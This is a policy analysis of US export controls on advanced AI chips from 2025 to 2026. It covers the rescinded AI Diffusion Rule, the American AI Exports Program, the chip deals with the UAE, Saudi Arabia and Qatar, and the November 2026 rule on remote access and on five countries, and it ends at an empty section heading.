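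- Sellers should watch for eleven warning signs of diversion and investigate new customers.

Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* reported that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere would violate American law. The guidance was more cautious. In it, BIS announced a presumption about certain chips and warned of the risk of using them. Even so, the warning is odd alongside a policy of open competition, because the administration would not limit how many Nvidia chips an Indonesian company bought but warned it against buying Huawei's.

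Steptoe concluded that the administration had changed its strategy without broadly retreating from export controls. The industry had not asked for such a retreat. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate committee that the goal should be "winning diffusion instead of stopping diffusion", and added that this still left room for guardrails. Lisa Su, who runs Nvidia's American rival AMD, asked for simple rules that would let allies use the technology while protecting it.

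### From permission to promotion

In July 2025 the administration went further and made exporting AI a government project. According to the National Law Review's summary, the export chapter of the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) directs the Commerce and State Departments to work with industry on "secure, full-stack AI export packages" for friendly countries. These packages contain everything a customer needs to use AI, from chips to finished applications. The think tank CNAS (2025) described the change as a move from restricting American AI abroad to promoting it.

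The plan attached conditions to this promotion. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring (2025), it offered the packages to members of "America's AI alliance", which it did not define, and Commerce was to arrange deals that met American security standards. Export Compliance Daily's *White House Calls for New Chip Equipment Controls, 'Creative' Enforcement* (2025) reported that the White House also wanted stronger enforcement and might require location tracking for exported chips. BIS had suggested similar checks to data center operators under the Biden rule.

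An executive order the same month created the American AI Exports Program to reduce other countries' dependence on AI from American adversaries. The Commerce Department took applications from April 1 to June 30, 2026, under the terms in the International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026).

A group of companies, called a consortium, applies together. Its lead member must be an American company with no foreign parent and with experience of selling abroad. Foreign companies can join, but not if they come from a "country of concern" such as China or if such a country controls them. The consortium doesn't need to have a buyer yet, but must offer all five layers of the stack:

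1. chips, servers and related infrastructure, including cloud services;
2. systems for preparing and labeling data;
3. AI models;
4. security for the models and systems;
5. applications for particular uses, such as health care or farming.

Commerce presumes that the hardware is American enough if at least 51 percent of its value comes from manufacturing in the United States. That could be difficult for a package built around chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan, but falling short does not disqualify a proposal. The models must normally be majority American-owned. In exceptional cases a foreign "national champion" can supply the main hardware or the model, but only for its own country, so a French developer's model could go into a package for France but not one for Brazil.

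American officials offer the approved packages to foreign buyers as a "menu". The sellers can get introductions to foreign governments, priority in export license reviews and referrals for federal financing. The Commerce Department does not guarantee any of the results, including the license.

The program had received 78 applications by the deadline, three times as many as officials had expected, and they warned that Commerce and the State Department were short of staff for this kind of work (IANS, 2026, *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race*). Commerce had intended to decide within 60 days of receiving a complete application, which meant about mid-September for the last applicants. It named the first 33 consortia on November 16 (Stan, 2026, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*). By then the government had replaced "artificial intelligence"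 with "Super Intelligence" in its official language and renamed the program the American SI Exports Program. Applications for single deals, which do not need all five layers, were due to open on November 30.

The 33 packages are offers, and foreign customers still have to buy them. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, urged the administration not to use the program to approve deals that companies would pursue anyway. Salesforce, an American business software company that leads one of the 33 consortia, illustrates this concern. By its own account, its technology already supported government work in more than 30 countries. The program will have achieved something if it leads buyers to choose American packages when they would otherwise have bought Chinese ones.

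Priority in license reviews is useful only because companies still need licenses. In November 2026, the same week it named the consortia, Commerce began requiring licenses for most non-American companies buying advanced chips in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Qatar got its chips through an agreement between governments, announced in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026).

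### When chips are scarce

The main objection to selling freely is that when supply is limited, selling a chip to one buyer can leave another without one. Suppose Nvidia can make 100,000 chips in a quarter, and American companies want 90,000 of them. Foreign buyers can have the other 10,000 without taking any from American buyers. If they want 30,000 and can pay for them, up to 20,000 of those chips would otherwise have gone to American companies. Sales to Malaysia could also leave fewer chips for buyers in Japan or Britain.

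This matters a great deal to anyone who thinks computing power decides who leads in AI. Anthropic told BIS that American dominance was "contingent on America's continued compute advantage", and sales abroad reduce that advantage if the chips would otherwise have gone to American buyers. BIS seems to have had a similar concern about China in January 2026, when it limited shipments of a product there to half the amount American customers had received. Scarcity also weakens the argument from revenue. If a company has more orders than chips, it can sell any chips that a quota keeps out of Brazil to a buyer in Texas, so the quota costs it little beyond the higher prices that extra bidders would bring.

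Supporters of open sales reply that American developers are rich enough to outbid most foreign customers for chips they really need. They add that many exported chips belong to American cloud companies, which can use them to serve customers at home. Chips also need electricity, and one running in Johor does more good than one stored in a warehouse until a new power line is built in Virginia. Over a few years, they argue, foreign orders give manufacturers a reason to build more factories, which reduces the shortage.

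A developer's bid reflects its own expected profit and leaves out any benefit to national security, which weakens the reply about bidding. The other replies depend on who owns the chips and where power is available, so they justify some foreign sales better than others.

Much of the remaining disagreement is about time. Sacks could say that a shortage lasts a few years, while a customer lost to Huawei may be gone for decades. But Anthropic thought powerful AI might arrive by 2027, and on that schedule the chips that matter most are the ones in short supply now. The government could also let companies sell freely but require them to give American buyers first refusal whenever supply is tight. That would answer the objection without country quotas, but partner countries would have to wait behind American buyers in every shortage.

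## Negotiated access, the Gulf deals and the withdrawn 2026 draft

After the Trump administration dropped the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025, companies in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia still needed licenses for advanced chips under the 2023 controls, so their governments needed Washington's permission to carry out their very large AI plans. President Trump toured the Gulf that week, and his officials began trading chips for investment in the United States and promises about security.

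Supporters of negotiated access want the United States to deal with other countries this way too, one at a time. A negotiator can ask each government for whatever it is best able to give, whereas a tier sets the same terms for every country in it and open sales require little of the buyer. Soliman (2026), in *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia*, calls the administration's approach "Compute Diplomacy".

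### What the two sides promised

On May 15, 2025, the American and Emirati presidents unveiled the first phase of a data center campus in Abu Dhabi that would eventually draw 5 gigawatts of power. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), it would be the largest such campus outside the United States. G42, an AI company backed by the Emirati state, leads the project with American partners. EnterpriseAM reported that G42 builds the first part, a 1-gigawatt cluster called Stargate UAE, and that OpenAI and Oracle operate it.

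Reuters learned of a preliminary agreement on chips the same month. Evertiq's *US to allow UAE to import millions of Nvidia’s AI chips* (2025) reported that the agreement would let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year through 2027, and perhaps through 2030. G42 would get a fifth of them, and most of the rest would go to American companies with data centers in the country.

In return, the UAE pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in American energy and AI projects, according to Fortune (2025). That is more than two and a half times the country's annual output of about $540 billion. G42 also promised to match in the United States whatever it builds in the UAE, as The National's *US approves export of Nvidia AI chips to UAE and Saudi Arabia* (2025) reported.

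Saudi Arabia agreed to invest in the United States too. Alper and Nellis of Reuters reported in March 2026 that the Trump administration also required formal assurances from the Saudi government before the country could buy advanced chips. The Saudi buyer is Humain, an AI company owned by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund. Hancock (2026) reports in *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk* that in November 2025 Humain announced plans to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips and Elon Musk announced a 500-megawatt data center in partnership with the company.

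### From promise to license to delivery

Microsoft got the first licenses under the Trump administration in September 2025, four months after the ceremony in Abu Dhabi. The licenses let it ship the equivalent of 60,400 more A100s, an older Nvidia chip, to its data centers in the UAE, according to The Nightly's *Nvidia stock climbs as US approves chip sale to the UAE*. At a TPP of 4,992 per A100, that equals about 19,000 H100s. Microsoft already had more than 21,000 Nvidia chips there under licenses from the Biden administration.

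News coverage sometimes confused promises with licenses. In October, Tom's Hardware's *U.S. finally grants Nvidia license to ship AI GPUs to UAE* mentioned 500,000 chips "coming to the Gulf region" in its headline, but that was the yearly ceiling in the May agreement. The article itself explained that the license covered only a first stage and that none of the chips were for G42.

G42 waited 188 days after the ceremony for approval. On November 19, 2025, the U.S. Department of Commerce let G42 and Humain each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, chips from Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* made the approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements". Humain's license covered about 6 percent of the 600,000 chips in the plan it had announced hours earlier.

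The first shipments under the partnership reached the UAE in May 2026, almost a year after the ceremony, according to The National's *UAE receives first shipment of Nvidia's advanced AI chips* (2026). The campus took longer. The UAE Embassy promised 500 megawatts for 2026 in *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*. Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* reported that by early December builders had finished two buildings for the first 200 megawatts and G42's data center company was starting to test them.

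The project faced security problems as well as licensing difficulties. *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) reports that Iran named the campus as a target and that the UAE decided to replace the single ten-square-mile site with a network of smaller, hardened ones.

In Saudi Arabia, Humain was serving customers with chips from Nvidia's rival AMD by the end of August 2026, as TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* reported. In October, eleven months after getting its license, Humain announced a program with Nvidia that was smaller than the license allowed, with about 27,000 chips and up to 84 megawatts. Installation was to begin before the end of the year, with larger deployments from mid-2027. An unnamed American customer will use 50 of the 84 megawatts, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW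 AI computing plan* (2026).

### The UAE rule of July 2026 and the Qatar deal

On July 10, 2026, BIS lifted the license requirement for certain buyers in the UAE. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) has the text. BIS moved the country out of group D:4 and into A:5, the group of close partners. That would normally have freed every Emirati company from the requirement, but BIS kept it for AI chips and exempted only:

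- Emirati government agencies, though not state-owned companies;
- G42 and its subsidiary Core42;
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries.

Other companies can ask to join the list. The Secretary of Commerce decides within 30 days, after consulting the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. BIS also intends to look favorably on license applications involving MGX, another Emirati company.

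G42's exemption expires on April 6, 2027, but if G42 has not become an American company by then, it can apply to stay on the list. Mattone (2026) wrote in *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese* that G42 must become American within nine months, which is stricter than the actual rule.

Qatar reached its own agreement in November 2026. The U.S. Department of Commerce will authorize up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028, 100,000 of them for QAI, the national AI company, and 200,000 for data centers that American companies run in Qatar. The department listed requirements on physical access, remote access and customer identity checks. It presented the deal as a follow-up to an economic partnership worth at least $1.2 trillion that Trump and Qatar had agreed to in May 2025.

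Dow Jones' *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips Combined* (2026) compared Qatar's allowance with the 35,000 chips it said Saudi Arabia and the UAE could each buy. But those limits applied to two companies rather than to the countries themselves, and the July rule had since removed G42's limit.

### What the 2025 rule would have given them

Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Qatar were Tier 2 countries under the AI Diffusion Rule. The table compares the rule's limits with the later deals, counting every chip in the deals as a B200 with a TPP of 36,000. That figure is probably too low for the GB300, a later chip that is faster at 4-bit arithmetic.

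| Limit or deal | In B200s | In H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Tier 2 country, 2025–2027 | 21,900 | 49,900 |
| Tier 2 country with a government arrangement | 43,900 | 99,800 |
| One national validated end user, 2027 | 140,700 | 320,000 |
| G42 or Humain, license of November 2025 | 35,000 | 79,600 |
| G42's share of the May 2025 agreement, 2025–2027 | 300,000 | 682,500 |
| Whole UAE under the May 2025 agreement, 2025–2027 | 1,500,000 | 3,412,500 |
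| Qatar, through 2028 | 300,000 | 682,500 |

The promised chip volumes were far larger than a Tier 2 country's quota would have allowed, but the first licensed volumes were not. If BIS had accepted G42 as a national validated end user, G42 could have had 100,000 H100s by the end of 2025, more than the table's estimate for its November license. BIS might well have rejected G42, since members of Congress had raised concerns about its ties to the Chinese company Huawei. Still, in its first year, negotiation brought G42 no clear gain over what the tiers offered on paper. The gain came in July 2026, when BIS removed the limit.

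For American companies, the May agreement was more generous than the Diffusion Rule from the start. The rule let a company with universal status put at most 7 percent of its AI computing power in the UAE. The agreement left up to 1.2 million chips over three years for buyers other than G42, mostly American companies. To install that many within the 7 percent limit, they would have needed about 17 million comparable chips worldwide.

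The Tier 2 quotas were measured in total processing performance, but Commerce's announcement for Qatar gives only a number of "advanced chips". If the agreement limits only the number of chips, Qatar has a reason to save part of its allowance for the more powerful chips of 2028.

### The withdrawn 2026 draft

In early 2026 the Commerce Department tried to turn this way of dealing into a general rule. It sent a draft to other agencies for review in late February and withdrew it on March 13. It never published the text, so what outsiders know comes from press reports, above all Alper and Nellis's account of a document that Reuters had seen. Under the proposal, the conditions rose with the number of chips:

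- **Fewer than 1,000 chips:** even these could need a license. To avoid one, the seller would have to monitor the chips, and the buyer would have to use software that kept them from joining a larger cluster.
- **Up to 100,000:** the buyer's government would have to give assurances to the American government.
- **Up to 200,000:** American export control officials might also visit the site.
- **200,000 or more:** the foreign country might have to invest in American AI data centers or give security guarantees.

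These terms would have applied to allies as well. Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026) reported that the draft would have required American approval for AI chip exports anywhere in the world. A German company that wanted 60,000 chips would only have had to sign a certification under Biden's rule, but under the draft it would have had to wait for the German and American governments to reach an understanding.

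Alper and Nellis described some of these thresholds in terms of firms and others in terms of installations or exports. If the top threshold applied to each installation, a country could host five data centers of 150,000 chips each without promising any investment, whereas if it applied to the whole country, the second data center would trigger the demand for investment.

The draft did not cover model weights, according to the same report. When the draft became public, Commerce confirmed that it was discussing new rules but denied that they would resemble Biden's. It said it was considering how to formalize the approach in its Middle East agreements.

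Eight days later, the government website that tracks such reviews recorded the draft's withdrawal without giving a reason. An American official told Reuters that the rule "was always a draft and remains a draft". This explains little, because every rule under review is a draft, and two weeks earlier the department had thought this one ready for other agencies to review. More helpfully, a former official told Karen Freifeld of Reuters that the withdrawal probably reflected disagreement within the administration over how to reconcile AI supremacy with national security. This fits with Sacks's campaign for wider sales, but it is one person's inference.

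The American AI Exports Program does not seem to be a replacement for the withdrawn draft, although it opened three days after the withdrawal. The program promotes sales and does not decide who needs a license. Fudan University's analysis also treats the two initiatives as separate and parallel.

### The case for bargaining

A government that wants hundreds of thousands of chips will accept conditions that it would otherwise refuse. The Gulf states agreed to invest in American industry, let American companies run most of the computing power in the planned UAE and Qatari data centers, and accept American monitoring. Under Biden's rule, the United States could get security commitments from a company that wanted validated status, but it had no way to ask for investment. A government that cooperated fully could get its quota doubled at most.

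How much the United States gained depends on what the Gulf states would have done anyway. Their sovereign wealth funds needed places to invest, and American technology companies were an obvious choice in 2025. In the July rule, BIS valued Emirati direct investment in the United States at over $1 trillion but did not estimate how much of it was due to the chips. The changes at G42 are easier to attribute to bargaining, since a company is unlikely to consider becoming American without getting something in return.

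Negotiators can also write security terms for a particular buyer. In the UAE, BIS could exempt G42 for nine months, exempt eight American companies with no end date, and keep the license requirement for a trading company in Dubai that might resell its servers. A country tier can't distinguish between buyers in this way. Validated end user status gave BIS some of the same flexibility, but under a single set of standards. Saif Khan, a former Biden administration official, told Reuters that the 2026 draft could help stop diversion to China and make the largest AI clusters more secure.

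Supporters also expect deals to be quick, since officials can approve one project without first settling global policy. The July rule took effect the day BIS released it, without public comment. But G42 had waited six months for its first license and almost a year for the first delivery to the UAE. The July rule also allows 30 days for additions to its list, which is no shorter than the time Biden's BIS had planned for universal status.

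### Objections and replies

Critics suspect that chips will go to governments that please the administration, whether or not those governments can keep the chips safe. Khan thought the draft's worldwide requirement was too broad for a security measure, and feared that the administration wanted it for leverage over allies. The July rule partly supports this worry. BIS cited the UAE's export controls as a reason for better treatment, but also its investments and its "key role" during the American military operation against Iran. The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war* called the new access a reward. A country's help in a war is weak evidence that a data center there will screen its customers properly.

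A defender can answer that all export policy favors friends, and that Biden's officials never explained how they judged which countries had the right "ecosystem" for Tier 1. The July rule at least lists the companies it favors, though it gives no reason for including those eight American companies and not others.

Another complaint is that only rich countries can meet the terms. Indonesia or Kenya could not pledge more than two years' national output to American projects. The draft would have partly addressed this by asking for investment only on orders of 200,000 chips or more. The Commerce Department values Qatar's 300,000 chips at tens of billions of dollars, and a country that can afford such an order can probably also afford to invest in the United States. Smaller buyers would have needed only assurances from their governments, which cost little money. But assurances take diplomats'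 time, and a Kenyan request for 5,000 chips would probably have waited behind a Saudi request for 500,000.

Some members of Congress doubted that the Gulf terms were strict enough. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, called for "verifiable guardrails" in May 2025, as Fortune (2025) reported. Critics feared that Chinese companies would get the chips or use them over the internet. Commerce has since pointed to the Gulf deals' requirements on remote access and customer checks. Whether these requirements work depends on inspections, and outsiders have not seen the results.

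Finally, a deal may last only as long as the people who made it stay in office. The Gulf faced a minor version of this problem in November 2026, when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned briefly before the company reappointed him. Soliman told Hancock that the Gulf deals rested on agreements between governments and would survive his departure. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment expected Nvidia to honor its contracts, but thought Huang's personal relationships with Gulf leaders would be hard to replace quickly.

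Soliman's answer is weaker when an American official leaves, because officials decide how to carry out the agreements. Under the July rule, three officials judge each new company case by case, and their successors could judge differently. Commerce has promised Qatar its chips through 2028, and the next president takes office in January 2029.

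## The November 2026 rule and the case for licensing by risk

Eight months after the Commerce Department withdrew its draft, its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a much narrower rule. It contains no national quotas and no request that other governments invest in the United States. Its new license requirements apply mainly where BIS thinks a Chinese company might obtain American chips or use them over a network. BIS normally writes its own regulations, but according to its press release, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote this one and directed the work.

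### Data centers that serve Chinese companies

The first part of the rule applies worldwide. A seller needs a license to send advanced chips to a data center if the seller knows the data center will supply more than 12 million TPP, equivalent to about 758 H100s, to companies from arms-embargoed countries or Macau. As in the older controls, a customer also counts if its ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these places. China is by far the most important of them.

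The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reviews these license applications case by case. The rule covers data centers "wherever located", so a covered data center could be in Norway. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) places the data centers in arms-embargoed countries, but BIS already restricted chips going there. Under export law, a seller "knows" something if it is aware of a high probability that it is true, and it can't avoid the requirement by not asking who the customers are.

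The threshold is low. At an average of 40 percent of their theoretical peak, 758 H100s would need more than ten years to train a model with 10<sup>26</sup> operations. In three months they could complete about 2.4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, enough for a much smaller model. A Chinese company that stays under the limit can still do useful work on rented chips, but it can't use them to compete at the frontier.

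The license requirement applies to the chips, not the rental contract. Suppose a data center in Oslo rents 1,000 H100s to a company in Shanghai and then orders 500 more for a Norwegian bank. As the rule is worded, the supplier needs a license for the bank's chips too, because they are going to a data center that exceeds the limit. One large Chinese customer can therefore make an operator's whole supply of new chips depend on BIS's approval.

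An operator might try to stay under the limit by renting out 700 H100s in Oslo and another 700 in Bergen. BIS counts the two sites together if they are linked. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), sites are linked if a network lets them pool their computing power, divide the work between them and keep copies of the same data, so that they run as one. This works well against training, because chips that train one model have to exchange results continually, and a connection good enough for that would probably make the sites linked. But separate copies of a finished model can answer users without communicating with each other. A Chinese company could run them on 750 rented H100s in each of twenty unconnected data centers, 15,000 in all, without taking any of the centers over the limit.

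It is less clear how to count several Chinese customers at one site. Morrison Foerster describes a limit on the total access of all such companies, but Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* refers to computing power supplied to "an entity". If ten startups from Shenzhen each rent 100 H100s from the same data center, the data center is over the limit under the first description and far below it under the second. Morrison Foerster recommends that companies use their comments to BIS to address the threshold and how access is added up.

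Some data centers will take on Chinese customers after buying their chips. BIS treats this new use as an in-country transfer, even though no chip crosses a border. The owner or operator needs a license once the use exceeds the limit, even if the operator bought the chips secondhand. BIS also closed an older exemption for foreign-made products with only a small share of controlled American content, so a server maker can't avoid the rule by putting American chips into an otherwise foreign machine.

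The rule makes an exception for commercial recommender systems, the programs that choose which products or videos to show each user. BIS judged that these don't pose the same threat to national security, so a Chinese online retailer could rent 5,000 H100s abroad to recommend products to its customers. The exception will be hard to police because the same chips can train a language model overnight, and an operator that rents out whole servers may not see what its customer runs on them.

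Data centers that were already supplying Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". The rule gives the 90 days to existing services, although Johnson wrote that they were for companies with pending chip sales. Qualifying shipments already on their way get a separate 30-day period.

BIS seems to be on weaker legal ground with these existing services, since the chips arrived under the old rules and their use hasn't changed. Morrison Foerster calls the rule's assertions about the legal status of past deployments "contestable". The threat to future supplies may still be effective, because an operator that expects to replace its chips in three years has a good reason to apply for a license even if its lawyers doubt BIS's legal argument.

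A Chinese company can still rent chips in a Virginia data center, because a chip that stays in the United States is not exported. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* describes a bill in Congress that would bring some foreign use of American data centers under export control laws and require operators to check their customers' identities.

### The five countries and the American exemption

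In the second part of the rule, BIS requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within these countries. The Secretary of Commerce can add more countries after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. BIS also restores the 2023 requirements for country groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, in place of the Diffusion Rule's worldwide requirement.

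A company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States can receive chips in the five countries without a license if the seller reports the shipments. The reports are monthly, and the first cycle began on December 1, according to the investment newsletter *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (Gayed, 2026). This exemption covers only the country requirement. If an American cloud company in Malaysia rented 1,000 H100s to a company in Shanghai, its suppliers would need licenses, just as a Norwegian company's would.

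For small local buyers, the new rule is stricter than Biden's Diffusion Rule would have been. Under the Diffusion Rule, a university in Kuala Lumpur could have bought up to 1,700 H100s a year without a license. BIS has now deleted the exception for small orders, so the university's supplier needs a license for even a single server of H100s.

BIS also put pressure on foreign governments. It will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" and may respond with import restrictions, new license requirements or a lower status in the export control system. Import restrictions could hurt exporters of unrelated goods, such as furniture or coffee, because their government failed to stop a few server dealers. BIS may also punish foreign companies, for instance by adding them to the Entity List, which generally requires sellers to get a license before supplying them.

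### Foundries and the remains of the AI Diffusion Rule

The third part concerns foundries, which manufacture chips that other companies have designed. A Chinese company could use a designer in a third country to order AI chips from a foundry and describe them as something harmless. To prevent this, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) requires foundries and chip packaging companies to presume that certain advanced chips are controlled AI chips for data centers unless they can show otherwise.

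The November rule removes some of the ways to show otherwise when the designer or its parent is in a country where AI chip exports require a license. A designer in Singapore may now find it harder to have even an ordinary advanced processor made, unless the regulations treat the designer as approved or authorized.

Finally, BIS formally rescinded most of the AI Diffusion Rule, which had stayed in the regulations for a year and a half after BIS stopped intending to enforce it. Gayed went through the deletions, which include:

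- the worldwide license requirement;
- the country tiers and their quotas;
- the exceptions for Tier 1 buyers and for small orders;
- the validated end user framework for data centers, with its limits;
- the control on model weights.

Morrison Foerster reports that BIS kept two parts, an exception for companies that manufacture chips or handle them during production, and the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule. BIS needs that scope for its new control on data centers. Under the narrower scope of 2024, a chip that went from a Taiwanese factory to a Norwegian company in Oslo might have been outside American jurisdiction, no matter who rented it afterward.

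### The case for licensing by risk

If the danger is that Chinese companies will train advanced models on American chips, BIS should look for those companies among a data center's customers, wherever the data center is located. The AI Diffusion Rule did this only in part. It would have put a quota on a Polish cloud company with only Polish customers, while a Chinese company could have rented thousands of chips in a Paris data center for a training run below the frontier. Under the November rule, the Polish company can buy as many chips as it likes, but the Paris data center's suppliers need a license.

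Controlling only shipments also gives Chinese companies a reason to rent computing power. Renting took only a contract and was usually legal until November 2026, whereas smuggling takes shell companies, false papers and a freight agent willing to ignore this. The Institute for Security and Technology calls remote access "a path of least resistance" for companies that can't import chips. If BIS had made smuggling harder and left renting alone, it might have changed how Chinese companies got their computing power without much reducing the amount.

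Supporters can also note that the new requirements single out few countries. The Diffusion Rule put more than a hundred countries in Tier 2 and offended several allies. Now Poland and Portugal can import chips on the same terms as Germany, without a quota or an investment pledge. Their companies can find out what they need by reading a public regulation, which buyers in the Gulf could not do in 2025. Because BIS has fewer sales to review, its staff also have more time for suspicious ones.

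The rule is built around customers, but it also has a list of countries because BIS can't check the customer of a smuggled chip. The buyer on the paperwork may be a company in Kuala Lumpur, for example, and the real buyer appears only after a resale. If dealers in some countries are more likely to resell this way, reviewing their purchases in advance should catch more diversion than reviewing sales everywhere. The power to add countries to the list also gives other governments a reason to act against diversion. Officials in Manila who have seen what happened to Malaysia may look more closely at a warehouse full of servers.

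All this assumes that diversion and remote access are the risks that matter. Biden's officials also worried about the theft of frontier models, and the November rule does almost nothing to prevent it. A Polish company could build a cluster of 300,000 H100s in Warsaw without any guards, as long as it didn't rent too many of them to Chinese companies. An American developer could keep the weights of its best model there without asking BIS. Both would want to protect such expensive property, but neither would bear all the harm to the United States if a foreign intelligence service copied the model.

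### Objections to the rule

BIS has not published its reasons for choosing these five countries. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) criticizes the rule for lacking country-by-country evidence. BIS also did not show how much diversion it could prevent by requiring more licenses, compared with better enforcing the controls it already had. The standard is also uncertain, because the rule's summary refers to a "higher-than-normal" risk of diversion and its background section to an "unacceptable" one, and a risk can be higher than normal without being unacceptable. Outsiders can guess why BIS chose Singapore, the home of Megaspeed, a company that American officials suspect of diverting Nvidia chips, but they have much less information to explain the choice of Brazil.

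BIS may be relying on intelligence reports or open investigations that it can't publish, which would excuse it from describing individual cases. But it could still have stated its criteria, or given the number of suspected diversions in each country, without warning smugglers. A government that wants to stay off the list now has to guess what would put it there.

A short list also lets smugglers move to countries that are not on it, which the Diffusion Rule's general quotas were better placed to prevent. If dealers move from Malaysia to the Philippines, the Secretary of Commerce can add the Philippines, but only after someone notices, and by then several thousand chips may have been smuggled. Supporters of licensing by risk have to argue that this loss is small enough to justify the freedom everyone else gets, and that depends on how much smuggling there is.

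The exemption for American companies has drawn both praise and criticism. Gayed, who presents Nvidia's shares as an investment idea in the same article, welcomes a rulebook that "explicitly favors U.S.-headquartered companies over foreign competitors". A Malaysian cloud company now has to wait for a license, while Amazon can get the same chips once its supplier files a report, so a customer in Kuala Lumpur who needs computing power next month will probably go to Amazon.

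BIS has a security argument for this. It can demand records from an American parent company and fine it, and American courts have jurisdiction over the managers responsible. It has less power over a dealer in Johor who can close one company and open another. This is a fair reason to check American companies less closely than unknown local ones, but it hardly explains the treatment of well-known companies from allied countries. A Japanese cloud company can buy any number of H100s for Tokyo without a license, yet it needs one for Singapore. If BIS trusts the company at home, it could have offered it the same reporting arrangement abroad.

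Enforcement will be difficult because an inspector can't identify a data center's customers by visiting it. BIS has to rely on contracts and on what operators find out about the people behind them. Suppose a Chinese company sets up a subsidiary in Dubai, which rents chips in Norway through a German reseller. The Norwegian operator sees a German customer. The rule covers indirect access and requires operators to investigate their customers' ownership, so the arrangement would be unlawful above the limit without a license, but someone would still have to discover it.

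Bureaucracy Times also asks how the government will measure success. The number of licenses would be a poor measure because it would leave out the companies that never applied. BIS has also taken on new applications from five countries, monthly reports on American companies' purchases and requests from existing data centers all at once. The existing data centers must hold licenses, not just have applied for them, by February 17. If BIS falls behind, the delay will hurt the operators who came forward but not those who kept quiet.

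The best reply is that operators will do much of the checking of customers themselves. A company that has spent a billion dollars on a data center will need more American chips in a few years, and it won't want to lose access to them for the sake of one customer. BIS can also concentrate on fairly large sites, because a data center with fewer than 759 H100s can't exceed the limit unless it is linked to others. But a reseller owns no data center and has little to lose, and an operator that wants a customer's money may accept a thin explanation of who the customer is.

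The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the rule as an interim final rule, without asking for public comments before it took effect. Johnson reports that Commerce cited the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as its authority for this. He also quotes the American Action Forum, a nonprofit, which describes interim final rules as often reserved for "emergencies and other times of need". BIS had used the same procedure for the Diffusion Rule under the previous administration, but it gave companies four months to comply.

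Secrecy has some value here, because Chinese companies could have used a comment period to sign contracts and fill data centers before the controls began. They may have had warning anyway, since Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* reported that the administration might share a draft with industry as soon as September. But knowing the general plan would not have let companies object to the details, and Morrison Foerster found that some of the final changes were unexpected and would have major effects on many industries. Companies can comment until January 19, 2027, which leaves BIS only four weeks to correct any mistakes before the deadline for existing services.

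### One order under four approaches

Suppose three companies each want to buy 100,000 H100s, or about 1.58 billion TPP. A Malaysian company wants them for use in Malaysia, a Polish company for use in Poland, and an American cloud company for use in Malaysia. None has Chinese owners or plans to rent to Chinese companies.

Under the AI Diffusion Rule, the order would have been 152 chips too large even for a Tier 2 country that had doubled its quota and used none of it. The Malaysian and Polish companies would have needed national validated status, whose limit was 270,000 H100s by the end of 2026. The American company could have used universal status, but with at most 7 percent of its computing power in Malaysia it would have needed

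100,000 ÷ 0.07 ≈ 1.43 million

H100s, or their equivalent, worldwide.

For negotiated access, the table uses the terms that Reuters reported from the withdrawn 2026 draft. Under those terms, an order of exactly 100,000 chips would have needed assurances from the buyer's government but no site visit. If the buyer were an American company in Malaysia, it is unclear whether the assurances would have had to come from the Malaysian or the American government.

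| Approach | Malaysian company in Malaysia | Polish company in Poland | American cloud company in Malaysia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers with quotas (AI Diffusion Rule) | Needs national validated status, and perhaps a government arrangement | Needs national validated status, and perhaps a government arrangement | Allowed with universal status if it has about 1.43 million H100s worldwide; otherwise needs national status |
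| Open sales | No license | No license | No license |
| Negotiated access (withdrawn 2026 draft) | Needs assurances from the Malaysian government | Needs assurances from the Polish government | Uncertain; may need assurances from the Malaysian government |
| Licensing by risk (November 2026 rule) | Needs a license | No license | No license, but the seller reports the shipments |

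## Do chips sold to partner countries end up serving China?

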